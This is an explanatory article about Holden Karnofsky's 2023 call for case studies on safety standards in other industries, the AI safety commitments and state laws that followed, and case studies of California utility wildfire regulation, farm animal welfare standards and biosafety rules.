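# Holden Karnofsky's 2023 call for paid case studies on safety standards in other industries

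## What Karnofsky asked for and what was published

In May 2023 Holden Karnofsky offered to pay for short studies of how safety standards arose and worked in industries other than artificial intelligence (AI). Standards are sets of rules for companies or products. Governments impose some by law, such as those for nuclear plants and new drugs, while others are voluntary, though customers, funders or insurers may press companies to follow them. People were starting to draft standards for AI companies that spring, and Karnofsky wanted them to know what had worked and failed in other industries.

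Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and went on leave from it in March 2023 to work directly on AI safety, starting with standards. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, and has disclosed the marriage and the resulting financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI. His call for studies, *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* (2023), went online on 26 May. A public spreadsheet of finished studies followed on 20 June 2024, and he introduced it in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (2024).

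### The expected path from voluntary standard to law

The path begins when an organization, such as a government agency, nonprofit or industry association, publishes guidelines for AI companies. A typical rule might tell a company to test, by a stated method, whether its system has a particular dangerous capability and, if so, to delay release until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky wanted such a standard to be protective, meaning that companies following it would significantly reduce important risks. He also wanted it to be practical, so that a company could follow it without compromising its business more than the risk reduction clearly requires.

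Some companies might then announce that they will comply. They may agree with the rules and want to show it, want good press or a better defence against lawsuits, or have employees and investors who care. A company worried about less careful rivals may hope to get them to comply too, and one that regards regulation as inevitable may want regulators to start from rules it can accept. Backing out would then harm the company, at least through bad publicity. Over the years the standard's drafters revise it and enforcement gets stricter, which provides a basis for national and perhaps international regulation. Karnofsky hoped that this would make dangerous releases rarer and ease the pressure on companies to race each other. It would also give them a commercial reason to pay for safety research, since better safeguards would let them release powerful systems and still comply.

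A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that in many industries people largely agree on what counts as safe, so setting a standard only requires writing it down. But nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and experts disagree even about what sort of evidence would show it. The commenter asked for cases in which the people setting a standard had been just as confused, or had given up on a checklist and required companies to provide evidence of safety themselves.

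A member of JTC21, the committee writing the technical standards that support the European Union's AI Act, replied that the problem is smaller than it looks. If the experts can't agree on any method for verifying that a given kind of system is safe enough, the standard contains no way for that system to comply. Where the law demands compliance, the company may never ship the system to that market. The member added that the Act offers some other legal routes, but all of them involve expert scrutiny. On this view, wildly unpredictable systems are the easy cases, because the experts quickly agree that they have no test for them.

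The reply is sound for a standard backed by law, but much weaker for the first half of Karnofsky's path, where the standard is voluntary. A company that finds no way to comply can decline to sign, or sign and later rewrite its commitment. The difficulty of verifying safety therefore reappears as a conflict between "protective" and "practical", which a drafting committee can't remove by declining to agree.

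### What the studies had to cover

Karnofsky wanted the studies to address basic questions that people working on AI standards in 2023 disagreed about. Should industry associations or independent nonprofits draft the standards, and whom should they consult? How complicated and expensive can a standard get before companies stop adopting it? Should outsiders check a company's claims about its own product, and if so, who is neutral and knowledgeable enough to do it? Have voluntary standards often shaped later law? Karnofsky had already written one small study, on farm animal welfare, based on a single conversation. He had the impression that standards usually take a very long time to form and spread. He thought that if very powerful AI might arrive soon, people would have to "speedrun" the process, and that knowing other industries' mistakes was one way to save time.

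There are far too many standards to study. The International Organization for Standardization alone maintains almost 25,000. Most of them assure quality or make products work together, and companies have an ordinary profit motive to write those. Karnofsky doubted that such motives would produce protection against a global catastrophe, and asked for social-welfare-based standards, which exist mainly to protect the public, workers, animals or the environment. Within that group the call had clear preferences:

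- High stakes. The examples were biosafety, nuclear power, chemical plants, airlines and drug approval.
- Risks that are hard to assess, and auditors who treat the company as a possible adversary. An audit is a check, by the regulator or an outside party, of whether a company does what the standard requires. One labour standard, SA8000, tells auditors to interview dismissed workers away from the site. Finance looked promising too, because its risks are often hard to understand. (Karnofsky had heard that some regulators work every day inside the companies they supervise, but could not confirm it and struck the remark out.)
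- Conditional rules. Most standards are checklists. An AI standard might need to demand strong safeguards if a system clearly shows a dangerous property and lighter ones if it shows the property weakly.
- Failures as well as successes. Karnofsky's example was bond credit ratings, on which supposedly cautious institutions relied and which turned out to be badly wrong.
- Voluntary standards, above all those that had helped to shape later regulation.

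Each study was to begin by describing exactly how the standard works and then cover its history. Karnofsky suggested a long list of questions, including whether the rules came before or after the harm, how much access auditors get, how anyone knows that the audits are any good, what compliance costs, and what happens to a company that quits. Authors did not have to cover every question fully, but they were to back every key claim with a citation and a quotation. Karnofsky expected each study to run 10 to 50 pages, with the main lessons readable in one to three.

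The pay was at least $75 an hour for up to 50 hours by default, so a study that used all 50 would pay at least $3,750. Karnofsky would choose the proposals and recommend the grants to Open Philanthropy. Authors did not need to know the subject beforehand. They could read, interview experts, or use language models, as long as they cited a more reliable source than the model.

A footnote in the call illustrates the last of these. Karnofsky had an answer from a language model that traced the levels used to grade high-containment laboratories to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Karnofsky found no source for this, and an expert thought it false. A reader then pointed out in the comments that the conference's summary statement does recommend four levels of containment, and that they resemble today's. The reader had not found a document linking the two sets of levels. Fifty hours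 of work by a newcomer will settle some questions like this and leave others about as unresolved as this one, which is a reason for caution when a study makes confident claims about causes.

### The public list

Karnofsky reported that the project had produced several dozen case studies and called them informative and helpful. The public list has 40 entries.

| Field | Entries | Among the subjects |
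|---|---|---|
| Medicine, biology and chemistry | 8 | drug development, dangerous pathogens, research ethics boards, chemical plant security |
| Nuclear | 6 | international safeguards, US power plants, accident liability |
| Finance | 5 | bank capital rules (two studies), stress tests, payment card security |
| Aviation | 4 | the US Federal Aviation Administration (two studies), airline safety audits |
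| Information security | 2 | a US government framework, an international standard |
| Environment | 2 | the EU's eco-management scheme, forest certification |
| Miscellaneous | 13 | advertising, crash tests, fair trade, boxing, planetary protection |

Nearly half of the entries cover the medical, biological, chemical, nuclear and aviation fields, which fits Karnofsky's preference for high stakes. He most wanted studies of voluntary standards, but judging by the titles, only about a third of the entries concern schemes that companies join without being legally required to. None of the entries covers credit ratings, the one failure he singled out in the call.

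The list also covers a wider range of subjects than the word "standards" suggests. One entry treats CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model of scientific collaboration, and another describes the precautions NASA took in case the Apollo 11 astronauts brought back life from the Moon. At least two are about AI, including a study of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a paper on how companies could withdraw AI models already in use. These may be useful to someone writing AI standards, but they don't provide evidence about how other industries handled safety standards.

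Open Philanthropy paid for most of the studies through the project. Some authors worked unpaid, and some adapted or submitted work they had done for another purpose. The fair trade study, for example, was already written when its author mentioned it in the comments under the call, warning that it dealt more with the movement than with the standards. Some entries may therefore not answer the call's questions.

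The list includes only studies whose authors gave permission, so it leaves out an unknown number. Karnofsky had said in June 2023 that he was looking for public work, and that a confidential study would face a higher bar for funding and would still have to be open to a reasonable set of people. The list also omits at least one public study, *Case study* (2023), on wildfire rules for California's power companies, although its author says at the start that it was written in response to the call. The list is a poor basis for counting anything, such as the share of industries in which voluntary rules led to law, because authors picked cases that interested them from a menu chosen for its resemblance to AI, and some of the results stayed private.

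### Karnofsky's later writing

When the call closed, Karnofsky expected to post some reflections on the studies. In the June 2024 post, he wrote that he still hoped to do so but was publishing only the links for now because the write-up had taken so long. There is no sign that the reflections were published.

Three months later, Karnofsky (2024) published *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a full account of the kind of standard he had come to favour. In such a commitment, a company promises that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. The worked example is a model that could coach a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise, to the point where that person has a substantial chance (say, above 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.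 The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. Karnofsky had asked about this kind of conditional rule in his call, but the paper cites none of the case studies. It draws on AI companies' own policies and on research on testing AI models.

Karnofsky (2024) comes closest to a verdict on other industries in a shorter article from December 2024, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*. He notes that nuclear regulators quantify the risks of a limited set of accidents, and that drug regulators require trials with predefined measures of benefit and harm. Neither approach is possible for AI so far, because the feared systems do not exist yet and nobody can collect statistics on them. Karnofsky writes that mature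 risk management for AI could take decades, which would match the history of other industries. The public list includes studies of nuclear risk assessment and drug development, but he does not name them in the article's text.

Karnofsky concludes that AI companies should release rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products, and that critics should judge the companies more on how often they revise than on rigour. This is a little surprising from someone who had paid for several dozen histories of mature industries. The hope in 2023 was that learning from other industries would help AI safety standards develop faster, but by the end of 2024 the main lesson Karnofsky took from those industries was how slowly they had developed their own.

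### What had happened by late 2026

The voluntary stage began within four months of the call. Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, define responsible scaling policies. In these policies, a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general models) states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections and when it would have to stop. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presents them as a first step and predicts that voluntary commitments will not be enough. Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in 2024. Karnofsky reported that by September 2024, sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025.

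It is doubtful that backing out came to have serious consequences. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and went on to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that policy with a version that no longer implies a promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fall short. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the company's main argument that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down while others did not. A second argument was that the old rules rewarded the company for not noticing danger, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger ruinously expensive safeguards or a halt.

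Karnofsky led the revision and defended it in public. He wrote that nobody had a plausible way to meet the old policy's highest security requirements in the time available, and that the policy had always been meant to be revised. Some readers objected that Anthropic employees had described it to them as a firm commitment. Whoever is right, the episode resembles the case the standards committee member described, in which a system has no available way to comply. The requirement was not backed by law, and Anthropic changed it.

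Legal requirements followed fairly quickly. California passed SB 53 in 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, becoming the third state to put transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework for managing risk, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. That gives legal force to roughly what the companies had begun to do voluntarily, but leaves most of the content to them. In February 2026, Karnofsky thought that much of the most promising regulation amounted to requiring companies to have a policy of this general type, and that no law had come close to demanding specific, ambitious safeguards. He thought governments find it far easier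 to require what companies already do.

The penalties are modest. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. The fines may matter less than a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which will have the power to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

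From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. Neither of the other two states imposes this duty, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the terms described in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer still hires its own auditor. In September 2024 Karnofsky had outlined a sequence in which formal industry standards and outside audits would come first and regulation would build on them. Illinois instead wrote the audit into law before the field had had much time to settle what an auditor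 should look for.

None of this shows that the case studies influenced the laws. The company frameworks are a much more visible source. Legislators also had other comparisons available. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few months before SB 53 passed, uses its own case studies, including the early internet and consumer products.

The New York and Illinois acts do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, but a draft bill in the US Senate would override state AI laws. The bill would also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block models it judges unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

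## Studies based on interviews: California power companies and farm animal welfare

*Case study*, the wildfire report missing from Karnofsky's public list, took about 65 hours of research, interviews and writing, 15 more than the call would normally have paid for. It has no byline, but the contact address points to Coby Joseph. Joseph thanks four interviewees:

- Michael Wara, a Stanford legal scholar who advises the state's wildfire safety regulator
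- Melissa Semcer, a former deputy director of that regulator
- Tom Long, director of legal strategy at TURN, an advocacy group that takes part in the state's utility proceedings
- Marc Joseph, a former law firm president and the author's father

Coby Joseph also drew on press investigations, a 2022 report by the California State Auditor, and Katherine Blunt's book *California Burning*.

Three companies supply electricity to most of California: Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which is the largest, Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric. Joseph thought they might resemble AI developers. A handful of companies create the danger, and nobody can eliminate it soon. The danger grew quickly over two decades, while companies and regulators were unsure how large it was, where it came from, and what the precautions would cost or achieve. The public depends on the product and pays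 for safety through its bills. One big difference is that these companies are regulated monopolies, which should, if anything, have made safety easier for them. They don't risk losing customers to a less careful rival, which was Anthropic's main worry when it loosened its own policy.

### How the system works

Two agencies share the job. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides how much the companies may charge, and it can fine them. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, usually called Energy Safety, has overseen wildfire precautions since 2021. It can't impose penalties itself, only recommend that the CPUC do so. Its main lever is a safety certificate, which a company obtains in roughly these steps:

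1. The company writes a Wildfire Mitigation Plan, which covers three years and needs an update every year. The plan describes how the company will build, maintain and run its lines so as to minimize the risk of a catastrophic fire. Energy Safety looks at feasibility, risk reduction for the money and progress since last year, and can send the plan back for revision.
2. An outside contractor assesses the company's safety culture through a workforce survey, interviews, site visits and a self-assessment by management. To stay in good standing, the company only has to agree to act on the findings.
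3. Energy Safety approves a pay structure for executives that promotes safety. The board of directors sets up a safety committee and reports to both agencies.
4. The company shows that it is carrying out its plan. Energy Safety judges this by what the company has done and ignores how many fires resulted, according to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *SB 254 Resiliency Study Submission to the California Earthquake Authority* (2026).

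Energy Safety also inspects equipment in the field and audits tree-cutting, and the company reports each year on its own compliance. An independent evaluator also checks the company. The company hires this evaluator, as AI developers will under the Illinois audit law, but must choose from a list that Energy Safety has approved.

The certificate is valuable because of the California Wildfire Fund, which works as insurance against very large claims. Suppose a company's equipment starts a fire that does $10 billion of damage. The company and its insurers pay roughly the first $1 billion, and the fund can cover the other $9 billion. The CPUC then decides whether the company acted reasonably. If so, the company owes the fund nothing. A company with a certificate is presumed to have acted reasonably. If the CPUC finds otherwise, the law caps what the company must repay, unless it consciously disregarded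 safety. A company without a certificate must prove that it acted reasonably, and if it fails, it owes the fund the full $9 billion.

### Twelve years from the first warning

In 2007, equipment belonging to San Diego Gas & Electric started a fire that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,500 homes. The CPUC opened hearings on fire safety the next year, but they were slow and adversarial. In 2012 the CPUC ordered the two southern companies to write fire prevention plans, but asked PG&E only to make a "good faith" effort to find out whether it needed one. PG&E decided it didn't and sent a six-page summary. In 2014 the CPUC began requiring companies to report every fire their equipment started. Previously they had reported only fires above 100 acres.

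None of this prepared PG&E for 2017, when its equipment started 17 of the 21 major fires in Northern California, including fires that killed 44 people. The legislature then made wildfire plans mandatory. In November 2018, before the first plans were due, an old and poorly inspected PG&E line ignited the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people in and around Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, the same year the companies submitted their first plans. In 2020 the regulator approved plans despite finding "serious deficiencies" in them.

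Joseph estimates that rules with a real effect on all three companies arrived 5 to 10 years or more after the danger was clear. The range is wide because people disagree about when the danger became clear. Counting from the 2007 fire to the first plans, the delay was 12 years. Joseph also points to missed warnings, such as a gas pipeline explosion in 2010 that exposed a poor safety culture at PG&E. The explosion led to reforms in the gas division, but a prosecutor later found nearly the same problems in the company's electricity division.

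Most of the delay came before anyone with power decided to act. Two of the three companies fought most of the proposed rules, and from 2008 to 2018 the CPUC employed no wildfire prevention specialists. Once the legislature acted, plans followed within about two years. Faster drafting of the kind Karnofsky hoped for would have saved only a small part of the twelve years. Biosafety rules raise the same question of whether regulators can act before a disaster.

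### Fines, liability and profit

After the Camp Fire, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The court fined it only $3.5 million, apparently because the law limited the amount. The CPUC penalized PG&E $1.9 billion for the same fire, the largest penalty that Joseph found. But PG&E faced even more in liabilities for the fires of 2017 and 2018, up to $30 billion.

Those liabilities arise from a doctrine called inverse condemnation. A government that takes private land for a public purpose must compensate the owner, and in 1999 a California court applied the same reasoning to private power companies whose equipment starts a fire. These companies must pay the victims for property damage even if they did nothing wrong. Joseph's interviewees thought this strict liability had influenced the companies far more than any fine.

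Still, the liability rule worked on one company and failed on another. San Diego Gas & Electric overhauled its fire prevention after victims of the 2007 fire sued it, but PG&E kept underspending on maintenance under the same rule. This may be partly because a company can't lose more than it is worth. When PG&E owed more than it could pay, some of the loss fell on the people it had harmed. Rittiman (2022), in *PG&E quietly declared 'safe company' by Gov. Newsom's administration*, reported that fire victims lost money because they had received part of their compensation in company shares. Liability for an AI catastrophe would have the same limit and would probably reach it sooner, since the damage could be much greater than a wildfire's.

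The state has since weakened the incentive that Joseph's interviewees considered strongest. The Wildfire Fund protects companies from part of the cost, and the CPUC has also suggested modifying strict liability or capping some kinds of damages, according to Nossaman's *Key Takeaways from the California Public Utilities Commission SB 254 Wildfire Report*.

The way California sets electricity prices also gives power companies a reason to underspend on maintenance. When a company makes an approved investment, such as a new line, customers repay the cost plus a regulated profit. For running costs, such as trimming trees, customers pay only the amount the company forecast, and the company keeps whatever it doesn't spend. If it forecasts $100 million for trimming and spends $80 million, it keeps $20 million. Press reports and Joseph's interviewees described this as a main reason for the poor maintenance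 that led to the fires.

The interviewees also thought it explained PG&E's enthusiasm for burying power lines. A study by Southern California Edison found that covering bare wires with insulation reduced risk four times as much per dollar as burying them. The companies estimate that covering a line removes 64 to 72 percent of its fire risk and burying it removes about 98 percent, according to figures collected by the state's Wildfire Safety Advisory Board (2025). Together, these figures imply that burying a mile of line costs five or six times as much as covering it. But covering leaves about a third of the risk on each line, so a regulator worried mainly about rare catastrophes might still choose to bury the few most dangerous stretches.

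Executive pay was supposed to counteract some of this. The law allows companies to tie all incentive pay to safety and cancel it after a catastrophic fire that kills people. But the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety reports that safety made up only 7.3 to 8.1 percent of total executive pay at Southern California Edison in 2025, and 9.5 to 11.1 percent at San Diego Gas & Electric. Only PG&E counts safety in its long-term incentives, which it has had to do since its bankruptcy. Wara told Joseph that the rule would work much better if executives had to wait ten years or more for their pay and could lose it if a disaster happened before then.

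### Rejected proposals and voluntary practices

At the CPUC's 2008 hearings, activists made three proposals that the companies or the CPUC resisted. The first was a duty to report every fire, which the CPUC adopted six years later. The second was detailed maps of fire-prone areas, which the CPUC required in a weaker form in 2018. The third was contingency plans for extreme winds. Joseph thinks this third proposal laid the foundation for the fire plans of 2012 and 2019, but could not confirm it.

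California paid these critics through a CPUC programme that compensates outsiders who make a "substantial contribution" to a proceeding. By 2020 the activists estimated that they had received close to $700,000. Long said the programme had been important in building up a group of outside experts, although TURN also receives money from it. AI regulators could copy the idea fairly easily, which would give them technical advice from people who don't depend on AI companies for their income.

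San Diego Gas & Electric is the closest match to Karnofsky's hope that voluntary practices would shape later law. In 2008 it asked permission to switch off power lines in dangerous weather. The CPUC refused, but allowed the practice from 2012, and shutoffs are now an important tool for all three companies. The two southern companies also had policies to stop devices called reclosers from automatically re-energizing a faulty line during fire season. PG&E had no such policy, and its reclosers may have contributed to a 2017 fire that killed three people. After that fire, the state required a recloser policy.

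Energy Safety now uses this sort of comparison deliberately. In 2023 it told PG&E to compare its handling of hazardous trees with that of the other two companies and to explain every difference. In this way, a careful company can raise what the regulator expects of the others. But San Diego Gas & Electric became careful only after a disaster and a lawsuit, and the other companies mostly caught up after disasters of their own.

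### A certificate that is hard to refuse

By October 2023, Energy Safety had never refused a safety certificate. In early 2022 it renewed PG&E's shortly after state investigators had blamed the company for the Dixie fire, which burned almost a million acres. PG&E planned to draw $150 million from the Wildfire Fund for the damage, according to Rittiman. A year later, Energy Safety found that PG&E had "failed to substantially comply" with its 2020 plan, but by then the finding was of little use for judging the company's newer plans.

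The State Auditor complained in 2022 that a company's failure to carry out earlier plans did not affect whether it got a certificate. Energy Safety replied that using the certificate as a punishment would make it less effective at encouraging investment in safety. It similarly defended its approval of deficient plans, arguing that a stricter test would have meant years of rejections, and that without approved plans it would have had no promises to hold the companies to.

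This is a reasonable defence in the short run, and Joseph's interviewees said that the companies do fear losing the certificate and spend heavily to keep it. One interviewee called the review of plans a "negotiation, not a binary decision". But the regulator's bargaining position is weak because a refusal would also hurt the public. It could lower the company's credit rating and raise its borrowing costs, which customers would pay. Joseph calls such companies "too-important-to-fail" and warns that AI developers could become like them once governments and businesses depend on their systems.

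Events in 2026 illustrate the problem. *Edison CEO Warns Wildfire Impasse Risks Higher Customer Bills* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Southern California Edison's customers face hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs if the utility's credit rating falls to junk. The chief executive of the utility's parent company used the prospect of higher costs to press for changes to the wildfire laws, and warned in October that delay into 2027 would have "significant and costly consequences" (DiGangi, 2026, *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'*).

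Smaller penalties could have given regulators an option short of refusal, but the CPUC made little use of them. In 2014 it gave its staff the power to fine companies for violations found in audits, but by November 2021 they had never used it. In one case the CPUC fined a company $2.5 million for nearly 55,000 missed or late pole inspections and similar violations, or about $45 each. Audits in 2020 had found about 2,600 violations of the same rule in two districts but led to no fine.

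### Did the risk fall?

All the experts Joseph spoke to in 2023 agreed that the new system was much better at reducing wildfire risk, and they indicated that the risk from power equipment had fallen significantly. Joseph warned that the experts might be biased because they had worked with Energy Safety. As a partial check, the table totals the fires, or "ignitions", that the three companies reported to Energy Safety, using official figures from the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board. The high fire-threat district is the area where the state considers such fires most dangerous.

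| Year | All ignitions | In the high fire-threat district |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 604 | 198 |
| 2017 | 712 | 248 |
| 2019 | 624 | 167 |
| 2021 | 664 | 191 |
| 2022 | 607 | 142 |
| 2023 | 479 | 90 |
| 2024 | 696 | 152 |

Joseph's interviewees spoke in the year with the fewest ignitions of the decade, and the number rose again the next year. The companies began carrying out their plans in 2020. In the dangerous areas, ignitions fell by about a fifth, from an average of about 201 a year in the five years before 2020 to 159 a year in the five years from 2020. In a draft of the board's *Recommendations to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety* (2025), its staff saw no trend in total ignitions but an apparent decline in the high-threat district.

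The evidence for particular precautions is better. Researchers at Berkeley's Haas business school compared PG&E circuits that started with similar risk. They found that settings that cut the power within a fraction of a second of a fault reduced the chance of an ignition on a high-risk day by 82 percent. So the experts were probably right that some of the new measures work.

But the number of ignitions is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because a few fires cause most of the damage. In January 2025 the Eaton fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. Fire investigators concluded in August 2026 that electrical arcing on an out-of-service Southern California Edison tower had started it, according to ABC News' *Southern California Edison equipment blamed for 2025 Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026). The fire shows that a catastrophe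 on the scale the plans were meant to prevent could still happen five years after they took effect. The risk may have fallen all the same, since the weather was extreme and luck plays a large part in any single fire.

Some of Joseph's interviewees had worried about this. One said that the companies' computer models handled the average fire well but extreme fires badly. Another said that companies could choose whether to analyse average risk or tail risk (the risk of a rare but extremely damaging event), and generally chose average risk. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026) supports this concern. It advises caution about decisions based on the models' estimates of absolute risk, and recommends requiring companies to check whether ranking circuits by worst cases changes which ones appear most dangerous.

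The interviews were most useful for details that rarely appear in official documents, such as which analysis companies prefer to submit or how reluctant a regulator is to use its main power. They were much less reliable on whether the system had reduced the risk. Two of the four named interviewees had worked for or advised the regulator they were assessing. None is listed as having worked for a power company, so the account of the companies' motives comes from critics, regulators and journalists. Joseph also attributes many claims only to "one expert", so it is hard to tell how many people held a given view.

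### Karnofsky's study of farm animal welfare

Karnofsky's own study, which he summarized in the call, is based on much less evidence. His only source was a single conversation with Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animal welfare. Bollard knew the field well, but he was also Karnofsky's colleague and had a stake in how people viewed farm animal welfare campaigns.

Several competing standards cover the treatment of farm animals. Some mostly codify existing industry practice, and nearly every company follows them. Independent nonprofits run others, which are stricter and attract fewer companies. When drafters revise a standard, they tend to aim for about the same participation as before, so the first version has a lasting influence on how strict later versions are. Karnofsky concluded that early decisions about AI standards could be crucial, though a group that dislikes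 an existing standard can still start a competing one.

California's experience suggests that this applies mainly to voluntary standards. Energy Safety accepted weak plans in 2020 and then demanded more each year, which it could do because the companies had no way to opt out. The drafters of a voluntary standard risk losing members each time they tighten it.

Bollard believed that activists, including those who held protests and took no part in drafting standards, had been important in persuading many companies to accept higher standards over the previous decade. The California study is some evidence that outside pressure helps, although activists there worked through formal hearings and waited years for results.

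Karnofsky also learned that a company has reasons to keep its word even if nobody audits it. If it claims to follow a standard and doesn't, a whistleblower or undercover investigator may expose it, and the false claim could count as fraud against its customers or shareholders. This would apply to AI companies too, but probably less strongly. Karnofsky noted that farm animal standards are fairly easy to check. An investigator with a hidden camera can film a crowded barn, whereas it may take months of expert work to show that a company tested an AI model inadequately. The threat of being caught also does little to stop a company from openly weakening its promise.

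Bollard's most practical suggestion was to hold "listening meetings" with companies and other affected groups before drafting has gone far, so that these groups feel included and the drafters hear their objections. Karnofsky passed this on to people working on AI standards.

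## Surveys of the rules for dangerous biological research

In the 1970s, biologists agreed on safety rules for a new technology before it had hurt anyone. Rose Hadshar found that such foresight is unusual in *Standards in biosafety & biosecurity* (2023), an overview written for the consultancy Arb Research in response to Karnofsky's call. The overview took about 40 hours of background reading, research into individual standards and interviews with experts. It does not name the experts because Hadshar had not asked them for permission to cite them publicly.

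The rules serve two main purposes. Biosafety rules aim to prevent accidental infections and leaks, and biosecurity rules aim to prevent theft and deliberate misuse. Four sets of rules matter most here:

- **The recombinant DNA guidelines (1976).** Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, requires its grantees to follow the guidelines. Everyone else may choose.
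- ***Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, or BMBL (1984).** This voluntary US manual sorts laboratories into biosafety levels and gives a code of practice for each.
- **The select agent regulations (1996).** These are law. Anyone in the US who wants to keep, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin, such as anthrax or ricin, must register with the government.
- **ISO 35001 (2019).** This is a voluntary international standard for managing laboratory risks. An expert who helped to set it up told Hadshar that it wasn't clear many laboratories had adopted it. Reading it costs money.

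Most US rules therefore apply only to laboratories that take federal money. Hadshar concluded that a rich American could legally build a dangerous flu virus in a basement, as long as the purpose was peaceful. This slightly overstated the gap in the rules, since the select agent list includes the reconstructed 1918 pandemic virus. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory safety beyond the select agent rules.

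### Hadshar's findings and their probabilities

| Finding | Probability | Main example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules were largely reactive | 70% | Select agent rules followed terrorist attacks |
| Voluntary rules prevented regulation in at least one case | 70% | Recombinant DNA guidelines |
| Voluntary compliance may sometimes be higher than mandated compliance | 60% | Companies and the same guidelines |
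| Rules often rely on lists, which miss new threats | 90% | Select agents |
| The evidence base for the rules is poor | 90% | Few requirements to report incidents |
| The same body sometimes funds research and judges its safety | 75% | NIH |

Each number is the probability that Hadshar would still believe the claim after another 40 hours of work. This is useful, but it measures how stable one person's opinion is. If the experts all repeat the same mistaken story, another 40 hours of listening to them won't change that opinion. The claim that voluntary compliance "may sometimes" be higher has the lowest number in the table, even though it's hard to imagine what could refute it, so Hadshar probably meant something stronger.

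The evidence that rules were reactive is strongest in biosecurity. In 1995, the year of the Oklahoma City bombing, a former member of a white supremacist group obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded in 1996 with rules on transferring dangerous agents. After anthrax attacks killed five people in 2001, it extended the rules to possession and use. Hadshar found that laboratory workers were getting hurt before safety rules existed, but found no accident that directly caused a particular rule.

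The evidence is poor, which should lower confidence in any claim that these rules work. One expert told Hadshar that the field is almost blind because laboratories rarely have to report how many incidents they have per year of work. Better reporting would help with common accidents but could not show directly whether a rule prevents a disaster that has never happened.

NIH has a conflict of interest because it both funds and oversees recombinant DNA research, but a historical review that Hadshar cites found no evidence that its role as funder had significantly compromised its oversight.

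### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer course. The instructor, Robert Pollack, feared the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and contacted Berg to insist that the work stop. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Mertz gave up the experiment. Berg at first saw no real danger but also decided not to go ahead after talking to colleagues.

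By 1973, new methods let scientists combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy was slow to respond, so Berg called a few people and formed a committee, which the Academy later made official, one committee member recalled (Baltimore (2022), in *Session I Keynote*).

In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists to hold off from two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes of a type their species did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Hadshar describes this as a pause on all recombinant DNA research, but it was much narrower, which probably made it easier to accept. Grace (2015) concluded in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research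 Institute, that all scientists observed the pause, even those who disagreed with it.

The pause was meant to last until a conference could assess the risks. That conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, with scientists from around the world and some lawyers, journalists and officials. It replaced the pause with graded precautions. Beeckman and Rüdelsheim (2020), in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, give its two basic principles: scientists should consider containment when they design an experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. There were four categories of precautions, plus a class of experiments that nobody should do yet. Some of the containment was physical. Some was biological, such as using a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. (It later turned out to be hardier than people thought.)

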